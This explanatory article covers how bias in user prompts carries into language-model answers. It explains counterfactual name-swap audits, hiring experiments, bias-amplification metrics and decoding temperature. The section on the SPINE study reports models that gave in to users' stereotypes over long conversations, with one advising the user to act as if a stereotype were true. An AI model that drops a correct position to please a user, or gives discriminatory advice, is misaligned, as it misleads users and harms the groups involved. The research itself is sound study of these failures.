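# Bias amplification in prompts and the limits of filtering explicit bias from model queries

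## What is bias in a query, and how is discrimination in the answer measured?

A large language model is a program that uses statistical patterns learned from an enormous body of text to write a reply to a query, or prompt. Many queries concern other people, as when a manager asks for a score for a job applicant or a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's history. Such a query often reveals the person's sex, ethnicity or religion, and sometimes contains the writer's opinion of that group. The answer may repeat any prejudice in the query or add to it. An obvious remedy is to remove the offending words before the model receives the query, or to tell the model to ignore them. Judging whether that helps requires a definition of bias and a way to detect it in an answer.

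Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people because of their social group. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines a social group as a part of the population that shares an identity trait, and reserves the word "bias" for differences that grow out of historical inequalities of power. That last condition is awkward for measurement because several recent experiments find models that favour women or Black applicants, and a measure has to detect differences in either direction.

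A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age, religion or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is a detail that does not name a group but is statistically linked to one, such as a first name, dialect, school or club.

Gallegos and colleagues distinguish between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a group loses out on jobs, loans or medical care. Representational harm occurs when a group is described in a demeaning way. One of their examples is a system that replies "I'm sorry to hear that" to a user who has written "I'm an autistic dad". That reply doesn't deny the user a job or a loan, but a demeaning description can easily lead to an unequal decision later. Hiring experiments mostly measure allocational harm, partly because a score or a "yes" is easy to count.

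US employment law makes a different distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact. According to the National Law Review's summary of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, disparate treatment means that an employer treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice affects one group more harshly, whatever the employer intended. A recruiter who marks down mothers commits disparate treatment. A rule against gaps in employment may have a disparate impact if more women than men have such gaps.

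In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the US Justice Department, declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional. In its view, unequal outcomes count only as evidence of intent to discriminate. The guidelines belong to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has since gone to the White House for review. The statute has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, as the National Law Review points out.

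### One query, taken apart

Suppose a recruiter attaches a résumé and asks a model to score "Maria Lopez, a mother of two, captain of the women's chess team". The recruiter adds that women tend to leave this job.

The words "mother" and "women's" are explicit group labels because they state Lopez's sex. The name "Maria Lopez" is a proxy. It doesn't name a group, but most American readers and most models would associate it with a Hispanic woman. The remark about women leaving is prejudiced content, meaning an assumption that openly disfavours a group. The remark may be accurate as an average for this employer, but using it to score Lopez still counts her sex against her.

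The categories overlap. Changing "mother" to "parent" removes the group label but leaves the mention of two children. Removing "women's" from the chess captaincy still leaves a modest qualification. The prejudiced remark about women leaving also contains a group label, so a search for "women" would match both that remark and the chess team without distinguishing between them.

### From the recruiter's keyboard to the answer

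The model in a hiring tool usually receives more than the recruiter's message. The company that builds the tool writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. The software joins this prompt to the recruiter's message and the contents of any attached documents, and the model processes all of it as one sequence. The model generates the answer a piece at a time, and anything in the sequence can influence each piece.

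*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used a system message that began "You are an HR hiring manager screening a job application" and required a one-word answer, yes or no. The user message contained the details of a job posting, then the candidate's profile as structured data, then a reminder to answer in one word. The candidate's name was one of many fields in the profile, so a filter that scanned only what a recruiter typed would have missed it.

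Four interventions are possible before the model answers.

| Intervention | Where it acts | Effect on the Maria Lopez query |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Between the user and the model | The recruiter gets a refusal and no score |
| Redact | On the user's text and, if the filter reads them, the attachments | "[NAME], a parent of two, captain of the chess team"; the remark about women stays unless the filter looks for it too |
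| Rewrite | In the same place | "Score this candidate on experience and skills", with the remark gone |
| Add a fairness instruction | In the system prompt or after the user's text | Every original word stays, followed by "Do not take sex or ethnicity into account" |

All four leave the model unchanged. Gallegos and colleagues also list remedies that change the model's training, the way it generates text, or the finished output. Redaction is based on fairness through unawareness, the old idea that a decision is fair if the decision-maker is not given the protected attribute.

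### The counterfactual pair test

Suppose the model gives Lopez 6 out of 10. That score alone isn't enough to tell whether her sex affected it. A tester can find out by resubmitting the query with only the group signal changed, so that it describes Mark Lopez, a father of two and captain of the men's chess team. If Mark reliably gets a 7, the words that signal sex made the difference, because nothing else changed. To test for ethnicity instead, the tester would keep the woman and change her surname from Lopez to Walsh.

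The recruiter's remark about women stays in both versions. Running the pair again without the remark would show whether it widens the gap. This is a simple test for bias amplification, which occurs when an output links group and outcome more strongly than a stated baseline does.

Social scientists used this logic to test human employers long before anyone tested language models. British researchers were sending out matched applications by 1970. The best-known American experiment is Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*. Earlier American studies had sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but two people are never identical, and the actors knew what the study was about. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés instead. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly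 5,000 résumés, usually four to an advertisement, and randomly gave each résumé a distinctively White or distinctively African-American name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because too few people identified them as Black names.

Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names. The callback rate for White names was therefore 3.20 percentage points, or about 50 percent, higher. By the study's estimate, eight extra years of experience would have a similar effect. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. The researchers acknowledged that a callback is not a job offer, that some employers may not have noticed the names,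 and that people with racially distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group.

This method suits language models better than employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to put the names on different résumés. A model that starts fresh with each query has no record of the first version when it processes the second, so a researcher can compare thousands of pairs that are identical except for the name.

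Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested for discrimination using 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answer matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. Without that check, a finding of no difference could mean that the models had not recognized the applicants' race or sex. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored higher than White ones.

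### Three ways to count a difference

Here are invented scores out of 10 for five résumés, each submitted once as a woman's and once as a man's.

| Résumé | Woman's version | Man's version | Man minus woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| E | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.4 | +0.4 |

The score gap is the difference between the averages, 0.4 points in the men's favour.

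Calculating a selection-rate gap requires a pass mark. If everyone with a 7 or more gets an interview, three of the five men's versions pass (60 percent) and two of the women's (40 percent), so the gap is 20 percentage points. Some researchers and regulators divide the rates instead of subtracting them. The result, 40/60 or 0.67, is the adverse impact ratio, and under the EEOC's "four-fifths" rule of thumb a ratio of 0.8 or lower is a warning sign. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates also give a ratio of 0.67, but the gap is only 3.2 percentage points, so it matters which figure a study reports.

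The size and direction of the gap depend on the pass mark. With a mark of 8, the gap doubles to 40 points. With a mark of 5 it disappears, and with a mark of 4 it reverses, because the only version that fails is a man's. The pass mark also mattered when Gaebler and colleagues had a model rate real applications, before they swapped any names. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants at a threshold of 5 and less often at a threshold of 4, although the estimates were imprecise.

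A standardised effect size makes gaps on different scales comparable by dividing the score gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. In the table, the variance (the standard deviation squared) is 2.5 for the women's versions and 5.3 for the men's. The pooled standard deviation is therefore √((2.5 + 5.3)/2), or about 1.97, and the effect size is 0.4/1.97, or about 0.20. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. It found a rating advantage for Black applicants' names of 0.047 points on a scale of 1 to 5, or 0.04 standard deviations. That is a fifth of the effect size in the table's invented data, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

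Five pairs are too few to prove anything. Only pairs with two different decisions can create a gap in selection rates, and at a pass mark of 7 the table has one such pair, résumé B. Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs for each of 14 models. With GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, the White name got a yes and the Black name a no in 953 pairs, and the reverse happened in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

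McNemar's test, the standard check on such a split, compares the two counts b and c by computing (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c). If the model had no preference, a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. GPT-3.5's counts give roughly 186, and the invented table gives 0. The 13 later models in the same study showed either no clear racial gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names, so one model's result is weak evidence about another's.

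### What a pair test cannot detect

The pair test is good at finding disparate treatment but largely misses disparate impact. If Maria and Mark Lopez have the same résumé and the model deducts points for a career break, both lose the same number and the test shows no gap, even if a far larger share of women than men in the real applicant pool have taken one. Gaebler and colleagues call the test a conservative measure for this reason, and point out that a system that deleted names before scoring would pass a name-swap test automatically, regardless of how it judged the rest of the application.

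The test also covers only the cues that the researcher changed. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through first names, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit statements in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They then compared how the cues shifted the models' answers across prompts. Black and White versions of the same cue produced almost the same shifts (a correlation of about 0.98), while different cues for the same group agreed much less (about 0.66). The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled, and in some cases the apparent direction of the bias depended on the cue.

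Hiring shows the same problem. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, varied names, titles and pronouns along with descriptions such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men, on 2,484 résumés whose work history stayed fixed. All five models gave the men's versions a higher average salary estimate, by 1 to 3 percent. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, the researchers separated the name, title and pronouns from the descriptive words. Where the first set had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. A test that swapped names alone would have missed much of the rest. (One can argue over whether "technical" is a signal of sex at all, or just a better thing to have on a résumé.)

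The wording of a question also affects the answer. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models in five equivalent ways whether they agreed with each of 200 stereotyped statements. In 17.1 percent of cases the answer varied across the phrasings. Some of that is randomness, since models can answer the same question differently on different occasions. In a matched comparison with three attempts each, answers changed in 10.5 percent of cases when the wording varied and in 6.3 percent when it did not. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, found a larger effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused to rate places for intelligence in 10 percent of cases with the original rating scale and in 61 percent with the scale reversed.

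Average gaps between groups seem steadier than single answers. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt four times, and the gaps changed only slightly. Vohra and Ravikiran first thought that two paraphrases had reversed their gaps, then noticed that the Black and White names in that part of the experiment were on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of wording almost disappeared. Neither team tried more than a handful of phrasings.

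The layout of the comparison did affect the results in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment. When they listed the same application under four names and asked for a ranking, the models ranked all four equally every time and, when asked the purpose of the request, usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. When the applications differed in quality, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the data cannot rule out that the two effects are equal. A comparison of Maria and Mark should therefore include both orders.

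## What does it mean for a language model to amplify bias?

A model amplifies bias if it makes an existing bias larger, so anyone who claims amplification has to say what the existing bias was and where they measured it. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) complain that most measures skip this step. They give the example of a translation model that exactly copies the patterns in its training data. The model has no bias relative to that data, but it may have a lot relative to the society its users live in if the data was lopsided.

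Researchers mostly measure amplification against one of three baselines. The training data suits a developer who wants to know whether the model is more biased than the data it learned from. Real-world statistics, such as the share of women in an occupation, suit someone who wants to know whether the model's answers misrepresent the workforce. The prompt is the right baseline for checking whether an answer is more biased than what the user wrote.

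Whether a model counts as amplifying bias can depend on the baseline its output is compared with. Suppose that 70 percent of the training passages about nurses use "she", that 88 percent of working nurses are women, and that a user has described a ward where half the nurses are men. The model writes stories about nurses on that ward and uses "she" in 80 percent of them. Its output is 10 points above the training data and 30 points above the prompt, but 8 points below the real-world share.

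Many studies instead compare a model's outputs with an even split between men and women. Researchers choose that split as a goal, and it isn't the model's starting point, so a departure from it shows bias but can't by itself show that the model amplified it.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) measured bias amplification in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. BERT filled in blanks in sentences about occupations and the pronouns "he" and "she", and the same outputs were scored against several references. Against an even split, the amplification of the link from occupation to pronoun was 0.137, or about 14 percentage points. Against English Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data, it was 0.037. Against US labour statistics for 2016 it was −0.125, meaning that the model had weakened the link. BERT could still be harmful despite the negative score, because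 it favoured "he" overall, which strengthened the link for some occupations and weakened it for others, and the average hid both effects.

### From cooking pictures to a formula

The measure of bias amplification comes from image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 60,000 images of 212 activities to train a model to recognise what people were doing and who was doing it. Women were the cooks in 66 percent of the training images of cooking, but the model identified the cook as a woman 84 percent of the time on new images.

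For each activity, Zhao and colleagues took the sex that appeared in more than half of the training pictures and calculated how much its share rose in the model's predictions. The average rise was 5.0 percentage points, and 7.2 points for activities in which one sex had a share above 70 percent. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, so the cooking example shows a larger effect than most.

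Wang and Russakovsky found several faults in this measure, one of which is that it ignores base rates. In a second set of photographs that Zhao and colleagues had used, men appear in 56 percent of the pictures with ovens, so the 2017 measure treats ovens as a male object. But men make up about 71 percent of the people in the whole set, so ovens are linked with women. The model exaggerated that link by identifying fewer of the people near ovens as men, and the measure recorded this as a fall in bias.

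The 2017 measure also does not distinguish between two kinds of error. In the same photographs, men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70 percent in the training data to 83 percent in the predictions. The model could have predicted too many keyboards in pictures of men, or it could have labelled too many people near keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky found that the second error caused the increase, and that the model recognised too few keyboards in pictures of men.

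Their replacement, directional bias amplification, is:

BiasAmp = 1/(|A| × |T|) × Σ [ yₐₜΔₐₜ + (1 − yₐₜ)(−Δₐₜ) ]

A is the set of groups, such as women and men, and T is the set of outcomes to predict, such as whether someone is a nurse. |A| and |T| are the numbers of items in those sets. The letters a and t stand for one group and one outcome, and Σ means summing the bracketed term over every pair of a and t.

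The term yₐₜ gives the direction of the link between group and outcome in the training data. It is 1 if the two occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, if P(Aₐ = 1, Tₜ = 1) > P(Aₐ = 1) × P(Tₜ = 1). Otherwise it is 0. Here P is a share of the examples, "Aₐ = 1" means that a person belongs to group a, and "Tₜ = 1" means that outcome t is true of that person. Comparing with chance solves the oven problem because it accounts for one group being more numerous.

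Δₐₜ is the change from the true labels to the model's predictions, which carry a hat. It comes in two versions:

- Attribute to task: Δₐₜ = P(T̂ₜ = 1 | Aₐ = 1) − P(Tₜ = 1 | Aₐ = 1)
- Task to attribute: Δₐₜ = P(Âₐ = 1 | Tₜ = 1) − P(Aₐ = 1 | Tₜ = 1)

The vertical bar means "among". The attribute-to-task version is the share of a group's members whom the model predicts to be nurses, minus the share who are nurses. The task-to-attribute version is the share of real nurses whom the model labels as women, minus the share who are women. The second half of the bracket reverses the sign when the data links a group with *not* having the outcome, so a positive total always means a stronger link.

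Here is a small attribute-to-task case. A hospital has 120 staff, 90 men and 30 women, and 50 of them are nurses. A model reads their biographies with the job titles removed and predicts who is a nurse. (The staff counts follow one of Wang and Russakovsky's own examples, while the hospital and the predictions are invented.)

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual nurses | 20 of 30 (0.667) | 30 of 90 (0.333) |
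| Predicted nurses | 27 of 30 (0.900) | 18 of 90 (0.200) |
| Δ | +0.233 | −0.133 |
| y | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the bracket | +0.233 | +0.133 |

Female nurses are 20/120 of the staff, or 0.167. If gender and job were independent, the expected share would be 30/120 × 50/120, or 0.104. The actual share is higher, so y is 1 for women. For men, the actual share is 0.250 and the expected share is 0.313, so y is 0. With two groups and one outcome, the amplification is (0.233 + 0.133)/(2 × 1), or about 0.183.

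By contrast, the 2017 measure shows bias falling by 0.2, even though the model has exaggerated the link between women and nursing. The measure falls because men are 30 of the 50 actual nurses (0.6) but only 18 of the 45 predicted ones (0.4).

For the Maria Lopez query, the direction that matters is attribute to task, because the concern is whether her sex changes her score. A model that makes up a story about an unnamed nurse and calls the nurse "she" is working from task to attribute. Developers can often eliminate this second problem by not having the model guess anyone's sex, as Wang and Russakovsky point out, but they have no such shortcut for a biased score.

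A model can score zero for bias amplification and still be unfair. If an employer has always turned away qualified women, a model that reproduces those decisions exactly does not amplify their bias. Wang and Russakovsky found this in COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk". Yet among people who did not reoffend, those in one racial group were much more likely than those in another to be labelled high risk.

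### How choosing the likeliest word amplifies a pattern

Some amplification arises only when a system turns its estimates into answers. The photograph model labelled 75.6 percent of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2 percent. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the model's cut-off so that it labelled the correct percentage as men, and amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The method Zhao and colleagues designed to reduce amplification had lowered it only to 0.021.

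Language models make a similar choice at every word. Suppose 70 percent of training examples link nurses with "she" and 30 percent with "he", and the model has learned those shares exactly. The model is then no more biased than its data, but the software still has to pick one pronoun each time. If it always picks the most likely one, a method called greedy decoding, it writes "she" 100 percent of the time, and it would do the same if the share in the data were only 51 percent.

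The usual alternative is to draw a word at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2:

0.7² = 0.49 and 0.3² = 0.09

0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.8448, or about 84 percent

| Temperature | "She" | "He" |
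|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and very high temperatures flatten them until every word is equally likely (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026).

The arithmetic is certain, but it is unclear how much it matters in real use. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found disproportionately high bias ratios with greedy decoding, though from only one text per prompt. *DIF* (2025) varied the temperature and found a lot of noise and no clear pattern across models. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared four decoding settings across 220 occupations. The settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in how often the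 model wrote about women.

That last result is weaker evidence against the mechanism than it looks. A low temperature should make "she" more likely for nurses and "he" more likely for carpenters, and these shifts would largely cancel out in the overall share of women. The lowest temperature that Thaler and colleagues tried was also 0.7, which raises a probability of 70 percent to only 77 percent.

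Training can also amplify a pattern, before the software picks any word. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues studied this in image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories, in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They created an artificial "group" by inverting some of the pictures and controlled how closely inversion matched the correct category. There was no bias to amplify when inversion had no connection with the category, but when the connection was partial, the models consistently exaggerated it, as measured by Wang and Russakovsky's attribute-to-task metric.

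Small models amplified the bias a lot, probably because they could detect inversion more easily than the picture's content. Amplification fell as the models grew, then rose again in the largest. Hall and colleagues suspect that large models can detect both the content and the group, and use the group to become more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. The models also amplified the bias much more early in training, when they had learned the easy signal but not the hard one.

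In their most informative experiment, Hall and colleagues blended two pictures, one showing the category and one showing the group, and varied how visible each was. When the group picture was faint, the models weakened the bias in the data. Once it was clearer than the category picture, amplification began to rise, and eventually the models strengthened the bias. This is mildly encouraging for prompt filtering, since deleting a group label should make the group harder to recognise. But these models were image classifiers choosing between two categories, and Hall and colleagues list language modelling among the areas that still need study.

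### What happens in language models

Bommasani and Liang looked for bias amplification in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. They examined its representations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each word in its context, and 250,000 texts it generated without a prompt. The representations linked gender and occupation more strongly than the training data did. Much of that extra bias did not appear in the generated texts, which were marginally less biased than the training data.

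Part of the rise and fall could come from a change in method, because Bommasani and Liang measured bias differently at different stages. For text, they counted passages in which a job title appeared near gendered words. For the representations, they trained a small classifier to predict which gender a human reader would associate with the job. They worry that the hidden bias might resurface when a developer adapts the model to another task. Whether it does depends on how closely a model's underlying bias tracks its behaviour when prompted.

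Few companies publish their training data, so researchers can rarely use it as a baseline. One exception is OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Thaler and colleagues generated more than 3 million responses from an early version and compared them with a sample of its training text. In the training text, only 28 of the 220 occupations studied appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The average occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split, or 75 to 25. In the output of the base model, which had learned only to continue text, the average split widened to 85 to 15, mostly in favour of men.

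Developers then train a base model further to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. One version of OLMo trained this way had an average split of 71 to 29. Another averaged 75 to 25, as lopsided as the training text, but it over-represented women in most occupations. The base model received unfinished sentences while the others received questions, so the prompts may explain some of the difference.

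Later comparisons with labour statistics also find that models overrepresent women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 75 stories each about people in 106 occupations. Women were the main characters in at least 80 percent of the stories for 35 occupations, and men for only five. In the median occupation, men were below 20 percent of main characters, compared with 47 percent in the US workforce. GPT-2 XL, which predates most of this further training, had male main characters in 82 percent of its stories.

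The models added women to nearly every occupation but kept the stereotype about which jobs are more feminine. Chen and colleagues ranked each model's occupations from most female to most male, then compared the rankings with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seemed. All ten rankings matched the ratings more closely than the statistics, though the difference was small for GPT-4o. An average across occupations would miss this stereotyped order, just as it hid the mixture in BERT.

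Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the change through four training stages of a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. They generated 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state anyone's sex. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first stage of further training, and 3.14 times after the last. If half of the base model's characters had been women, the second increase would put the share at 76 percent after the last stage. The margins of error for the three later stages overlap, so the rise from the base model is clearer than any change between those stages. Carpenters remained overwhelmingly male and secretaries overwhelmingly female.

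The researchers could not trace the shift to the data used in the first stage of further training. Female words were only 7.7 percent more common there than male ones, and most mentions of the chosen occupations were linked with men.

Gadhia and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the person's sex stated in the prompt. Further training made stories about men considerably more varied in content, while stories about women became only a little more varied or showed no clear change. This difference mostly disappeared when the model chose the sex itself. An explicit group label can therefore affect an answer in ways that counting men and women would not reveal.

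Image generators err in the opposite direction. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used 100 pictures per occupation from each model, and women made up 1 to 18 percent of the scientists, compared with 48 percent in US statistics. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covered 75 professions and found that image generators exaggerated male stereotypes but kept female ones close to the real figures.

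The claim of amplification is harder to support from *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5 on only 24 invented profiles of Italian graduates, half of them women. Each profile was submitted three times. The suggested job titles did not differ significantly by sex, but the adjectives did. For women, 27 adjectives were relational or emotional, such as "empathetic", compared with 11 for men. However, repeated answers about the same profile are not independent, so this result is probably less certain than the statistical test implies.

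Ullasci and colleagues then gave GPT-5 114 real job advertisements and told it to describe the ideal candidate as either female or male. It chose a man 81 times and a woman 33 times. It chose women for every human resources job and men for every technical and manufacturing job. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies the bias in its training data. But they tested the total against an even split, without GPT-5's training data or the share of women in these jobs as a baseline, so they found a strong stereotype but can't tell where it came from.

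Nearly all of this evidence concerns the attributes a model assigns to a person when given a task, such as the sex it assigns to someone described only by their job. A model that generates too many women when asked for fictional engineers might still underrate a real woman engineer.

### Is bias inherent in language models?

Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful bias follows from the basic design of these models. Developers train a model to assign high probability to text that people have written. To do that well, the model has to capture the regularities behind the text, including stereotypes and other harmful beliefs that people hold.

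Resnik's main example is the word "nurse". A nurse is by definition a healthcare worker. A nurse is also likely to wear blue at work, which is true at present and harmless to assume. A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion too, but it would be offensive to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is a nurse. All three statements appear in text as patterns of words that occur together, and Resnik argues that a model trained only on prediction has no basis for treating the last one differently.

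Developers try to correct this by training models on human ratings of their answers. Resnik argues that the raters and developers have their own biases, and that norms change. The method also deliberately keeps the model close to its original state, because moving it too far can ruin its ability to write. He compares the effort to squeezing a balloon, which makes it bulge somewhere else.

The argument better explains why a model would copy bias than why it would amplify it. A model that copied human text perfectly would show zero amplification relative to its training data. Amplification requires another cause, such as greedy decoding or a group signal that is unusually easy to learn.

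The inference from the "nurse" example is also open to challenge. Human text includes complaints about sexism, court rulings on discrimination and advice against making assumptions about people. A model could learn from these to distinguish acceptable generalisations from those that are accurate but unwelcome. Resnik accepts that a model can describe this distinction and answer direct questions without bias, but he thinks the underlying association can survive. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect. He admits he has no proof that models fail to learn the distinction.

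The story experiments partly support Resnik. Further training greatly changed the number of women, but the stereotyped order of occupations survived, much as the balloon comparison would suggest. But if training can turn a large male majority into a large female one, the original text doesn't dictate the result. The hiring experiments are awkward for his theory too, since several found gaps that were tiny or that favoured women and Black applicants. The theory predicts neither the size nor the direction of a bias, so it is hard to imagine a result that would refute it. His claim that a model that shows no bias on one test may still show it on the next is more defensible.

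To measure how much bias affects a particular decision, Resnik suggests comparing a model's output with and without information it ought not to use. (His formula takes the inverse of the difference, which would give the worst score to a model unaffected by the information, so he seems to mean the plain difference.) For Maria Lopez, that would mean scoring her application with and without the words that reveal her sex.

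## Does a biased prompt make the answer more biased?

The recruiter who wanted a score for Maria Lopez also remarked that women tend to leave the job. A model could dispute that remark, repeat it, or go further and advise against hiring mothers. Only the last response would amplify the bias in the prompt. Researchers rarely score the prompt and the answer on the same scale. They usually record whether the answer endorses the prejudice, or whether answers get worse as prompts get worse. These measures can show that a biased prompt does harm, but they are weaker evidence of amplification.

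Some bias appears even when the prompt contains no prejudice. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) had four models write profiles of people, given only a group label or a name typical of a group. One model, Command R+, described 60 percent of the people labelled White as conservative, and none of those labelled Black. With names instead of labels, the figures were 14 percent and zero. Any effect of a prejudiced remark in the prompt comes on top of associations like these.

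### Prejudiced premises

People tend to like being agreed with, so training a model on human ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to match the user's stated beliefs rather than tell the truth. A question that assumes a stereotype encourages sycophancy, because the easiest way to be helpful is to answer the question as asked.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested this with 100 requests for advice that took a stereotype for granted. A second model played a user who sincerely believed the stereotype and argued for it for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. A judge model recorded a collapse only if the tested model asserted the stereotype as a general truth in its own words. All four commercial models rejected all 100 stereotypes in their first answers, but in many of the conversations the tested model later asserted the stereotype.

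| Model | Endorsed the stereotype within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Never endorsed it, but gave discriminatory advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 62% | 16 of 38 conversations |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 55% | 6 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 21% | 2 of 79 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 20% | 6 of 80 |

The last column is the closest this experiment comes to measuring amplification. In one conversation about travel, the simulated user believed that people from a particular country were generally thieves. The model replied that the user did not have to believe this, but "you should act as if they are". It therefore recommended discriminating based on a stereotype it had declined to endorse.

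Three of the commercial models show some of their written reasoning. In 65 to 87 percent of the collapses that Tang and colleagues could check, that reasoning still contained the correct position even though the reply conceded, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the collapses. The models' positions weakened after 37 percent of emotional appeals, compared with 17 percent of faulty logical arguments and 20 percent of plain disagreements. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so those rates may partly reflect timing.

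The models resisted stereotypes better than ordinary factual errors, for which 65 to 97 percent of conversations ended in collapse. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers train models specifically not to endorse stereotypes but don't give them equivalent training on topics such as how traffic lights detect cars.

Few recruiters will argue with a chatbot for 25 turns. The first-turn result matters more for a single query, and it is reassuring because it suggests that a current model will probably not agree outright that women make unreliable employees. But a stereotype can still lower the score a model gives, even if the model's written answer rejects it. Nobody in this experiment asked for a score, so it would still be worth testing Lopez's application with and without the recruiter's remark.

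Models can also give biased answers when the user never states a stereotype openly. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated user steered by 240 stereotypes. With Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, between 18 and 20 percent of conversations contained at least one biased answer within five turns, compared with 3 to 13 percent when the researchers asked about the stereotype in a single question. Some of that increase arises because five answers give a model five chances to produce a biased one. The share of biased answers showed no consistent trend from turn to turn, and an unbiased answer often followed a biased one.

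Open misinformation had a much larger effect. Hida and colleagues also ran scripts from an older benchmark, with false stereotyped claims in the early turns and a question about them at the end. Five of the six models gave a biased answer in 84 to 98 percent of these conversations, and the sixth, Phi-4, in 38 percent. These were mostly small models, which may be why they did so much worse than the commercial models on their first answers in SPINE. The definition of bias was also broader and included answers that merely "normalise" a stereotype.

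### Charged wording

A user can slant a question just by choosing angrier words, without making any claim about a group. The slant probably carries into the answer partly through imitation, because a model continues the text it receives, and in human writing a furious question is more often followed by a partisan answer than a balanced one. Developers also want a model to match the user's tone, which is hard to do without adopting some of the user's framing.

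The most detailed company test of this is OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and a charged version from each side. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't being used.

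GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias. In one, "user escalation", the answer mirrors the user's political stance and strengthens it, which is very close to amplification measured against the prompt. The others are dismissing the user's view, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

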